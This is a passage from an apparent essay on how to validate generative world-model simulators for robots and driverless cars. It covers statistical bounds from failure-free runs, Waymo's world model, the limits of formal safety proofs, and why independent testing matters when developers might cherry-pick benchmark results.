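The questions about use, influence and consequence apply to any model, and so does the comparison with experiments. Applicability is harder to judge for generative simulators. Engineers can describe the tests of a bone plate by a few quantities, such as the plate's length and the load on it, and check whether the intended use lies within the tested range. A video generator starts from an image, and there is no obvious way to tell whether an image of a new kitchen lies within the range of those tested.

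Most generators don't let engineers set or read physical quantities either. Wang and colleagues checked 163 papers that present world models and found only six with a way to query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. Testers can still measure the real scenes. If they record each cup's weight and each table's friction, they can report the range over which the model's predictions held. Quantities they didn't think to measure remain a risk, as in the locked drawers example.

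### How much a run of successes shows

Even a perfect test record is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a robot fails with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability of no failures in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

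After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a robot that served 100 cups of tea a day would have about one accident a day. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the UN regulation requires an automated system to do at least as well as a competent human driver. Testing this on the road would take very many miles, because people cause fatal crashes very rarely. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It calculates that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate was no higher.

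The runs may also not be independent. If a robot makes 30 runs in each of ten kitchens, and whether it fails depends only on the kitchen, the 300 runs count as only ten independent runs, and the bound is about 26%.

Simulated runs are cheap, so it is tempting to make up the numbers with them. But a million clean runs inside a world model put a bound on how often failures appear in the model. If the model shows only a fraction $s$ of real failures as failures, the bound on the real rate is

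$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{s\,n}.$$

Xu and colleagues' baseline model showed success for 27 of 30 actions that had failed on a real robot arm, so $s$, the share of real failures that the model shows as failures, was about 0.1. With that model, 300 simulated runs without a failure would still be consistent with a real failure rate of 10%. More runs won't reveal a kind of failure that the model never shows.

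Developers can therefore learn a lot by replaying known real failures in the model. If it reproduces all 20 of 20 failures, then $s$ is at least 0.86 with 95% confidence, and the simulated runs are nearly as informative as real ones for failures of that kind. This helps only if the 20 failures resemble later ones, and the most dangerous failures may be too rare for anyone to have recorded.

### Tornadoes and elephants

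Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It uses the model to simulate situations its cars hardly ever meet, such as a tornado, an elephant in the road, or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. The model builds on Genie 3 and generates camera images together with lidar data, which are distances measured by laser. Engineers can change how the car drives, rearrange the road, or describe different conditions in words. They can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation.

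Waymo's announcement shows example scenes but gives no figures for how closely simulated drives match real ones. For ordinary traffic, Waymo could produce such figures by replaying recorded drives with the same actions. For the elephant scene, it can check the animal's size, whether the images and lidar agree, and how well its cars brake. The elephant's behavior is harder to check, because it may charge or back away depending on what the car does, and there are probably very few recordings to compare against. On NASA's scale, a simulator of such scenes couldn't reach level 4.

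How much this matters depends on the use. If the simulated car hits the elephant, engineers can study the failure and decide whether it could really happen, so the model has little influence on the final decision. An inaccurate simulator can still be very useful for finding faults, although it may waste some of the engineers' time. If Waymo instead counted clean simulated encounters as evidence that its cars are safe around elephants, the model would have a lot of influence, with little evidence that it is accurate. The same rollouts would need far more validation for this purpose than for finding faults.

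### When trying and seeing is not acceptable

Some failures would be too harmful to wait for them to occur in a test or after release. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes relying on mathematical proof in such cases. Under this proposal, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification or the probability of a violation stays below a limit.

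The proof applies to the real world only as far as the world model does. Suppose the verifier proves that a given policy fails with probability at most $\delta$ over $H$ steps. Suppose also that, at every step, the model's probability for any set of next states is within $\epsilon$ of the truth. Then

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le \delta + H\epsilon.$$

If $\delta$ is one in a million and $H$ is 1,000, guaranteeing that the real failure rate is below one in 10,000 requires an $\epsilon$ of about one in 10 million. By the $3/n$ rule, it takes 30 million trials to show that even a single event is that rare. Real errors may well be less harmful than this bound assumes, since many have nothing to do with safety, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

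Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, while the threats people most want to rule out involve living bodies and whole societies, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues also treat the world model as a hard problem. They rank world models by how much assurance each offers, and they place a learned black-box simulator near the bottom, below a model that experts have fully audited.

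One partial answer is to use a model that gives a range for any quantity it can't determine exactly. Suppose a robot must not push a cup off a table whose edge is 50 centimetres away, and the model puts the friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.6. A cup that starts at 1.4 metres per second will stop within 50 centimetres at any coefficient in that range, so the proof holds even if nobody knows the exact value. This can make the robot more cautious than necessary, because at a coefficient of 0.4 the cup travels only 25 centimetres. The proof also doesn't cover coefficients outside the range. If somebody wipes the table with a wet cloth and the coefficient drops to 0.1, the cup would need a metre to stop, so it falls off the edge.

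Supporters also suggest a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simple backup policy when the two don't match. This would help if a table turned out to be a little slippery, but not if the first mismatch were the accident itself.

Dickson's objection seems right about the most ambitious goals, such as proving that an AI system will never help to cause an epidemic. It is weaker for narrow systems whose surroundings engineers can describe with a few measurable quantities. In 2015, for example, researchers used a simple model of how aircraft climb and descend to formally analyse ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. They proved when its advice was safe and found situations in which it was not. Their world model was a set of equations that people could read and check. Nobody has a comparable way to check a video generator, so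 for now generated video is better suited to finding counterexamples than to supporting a proof.

### Who runs the tests

Developers run many of the published tests on their own models, as Baidu and some of WoW's builders did. The developer then chooses which tasks, baselines and versions to report, though this doesn't mean the results are false.

A laboratory can get an impressive benchmark score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Suppose it enters 20 versions in a public benchmark with 100 tasks, and each version has a true success rate of 50%. The best will score about 59% on average, by chance, but would score about 50% on new tasks. Developers can also raise a model's score by tuning it to the benchmark's judge, or by training it on data that happen to contain the test scenes.

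Yu and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks and objects hidden until the final evaluation, and testing with families of policies that the developer has never seen. They also want results reported for each task, with confidence intervals, because an average can hide a task on which the model always fails. But developers learn a little about the hidden tasks from each score they get back, so the organisers have to limit the number of entries and replace the tasks from time to time.

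An outside tester doesn't have to repeat all of the developer's tests. The developer is best placed to run thousands of inexpensive diagnostic tests, just as the manufacturer assembles the evidence in the UN scheme. The UN regulation adds audits of the manufacturer's safety management, and the proposal that GlobalAutoRegs records also refers to confirmatory track tests. For generative simulators, the developer could similarly handle L0 to L3 while an independent laboratory checks the gates at L4 to L6, with more real trials where the model risk is high.

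The laboratory would need more access than an ordinary customer has. It would have to send exact actions to the model, start from histories it chooses, and ideally control the random noise. It would also have to know which version it is testing, since a commercial service can change between tests, as Sora 2 seems to have done. Either the certificate would have to lapse when the model changes, or the developer would have to keep the tested version running unchanged.
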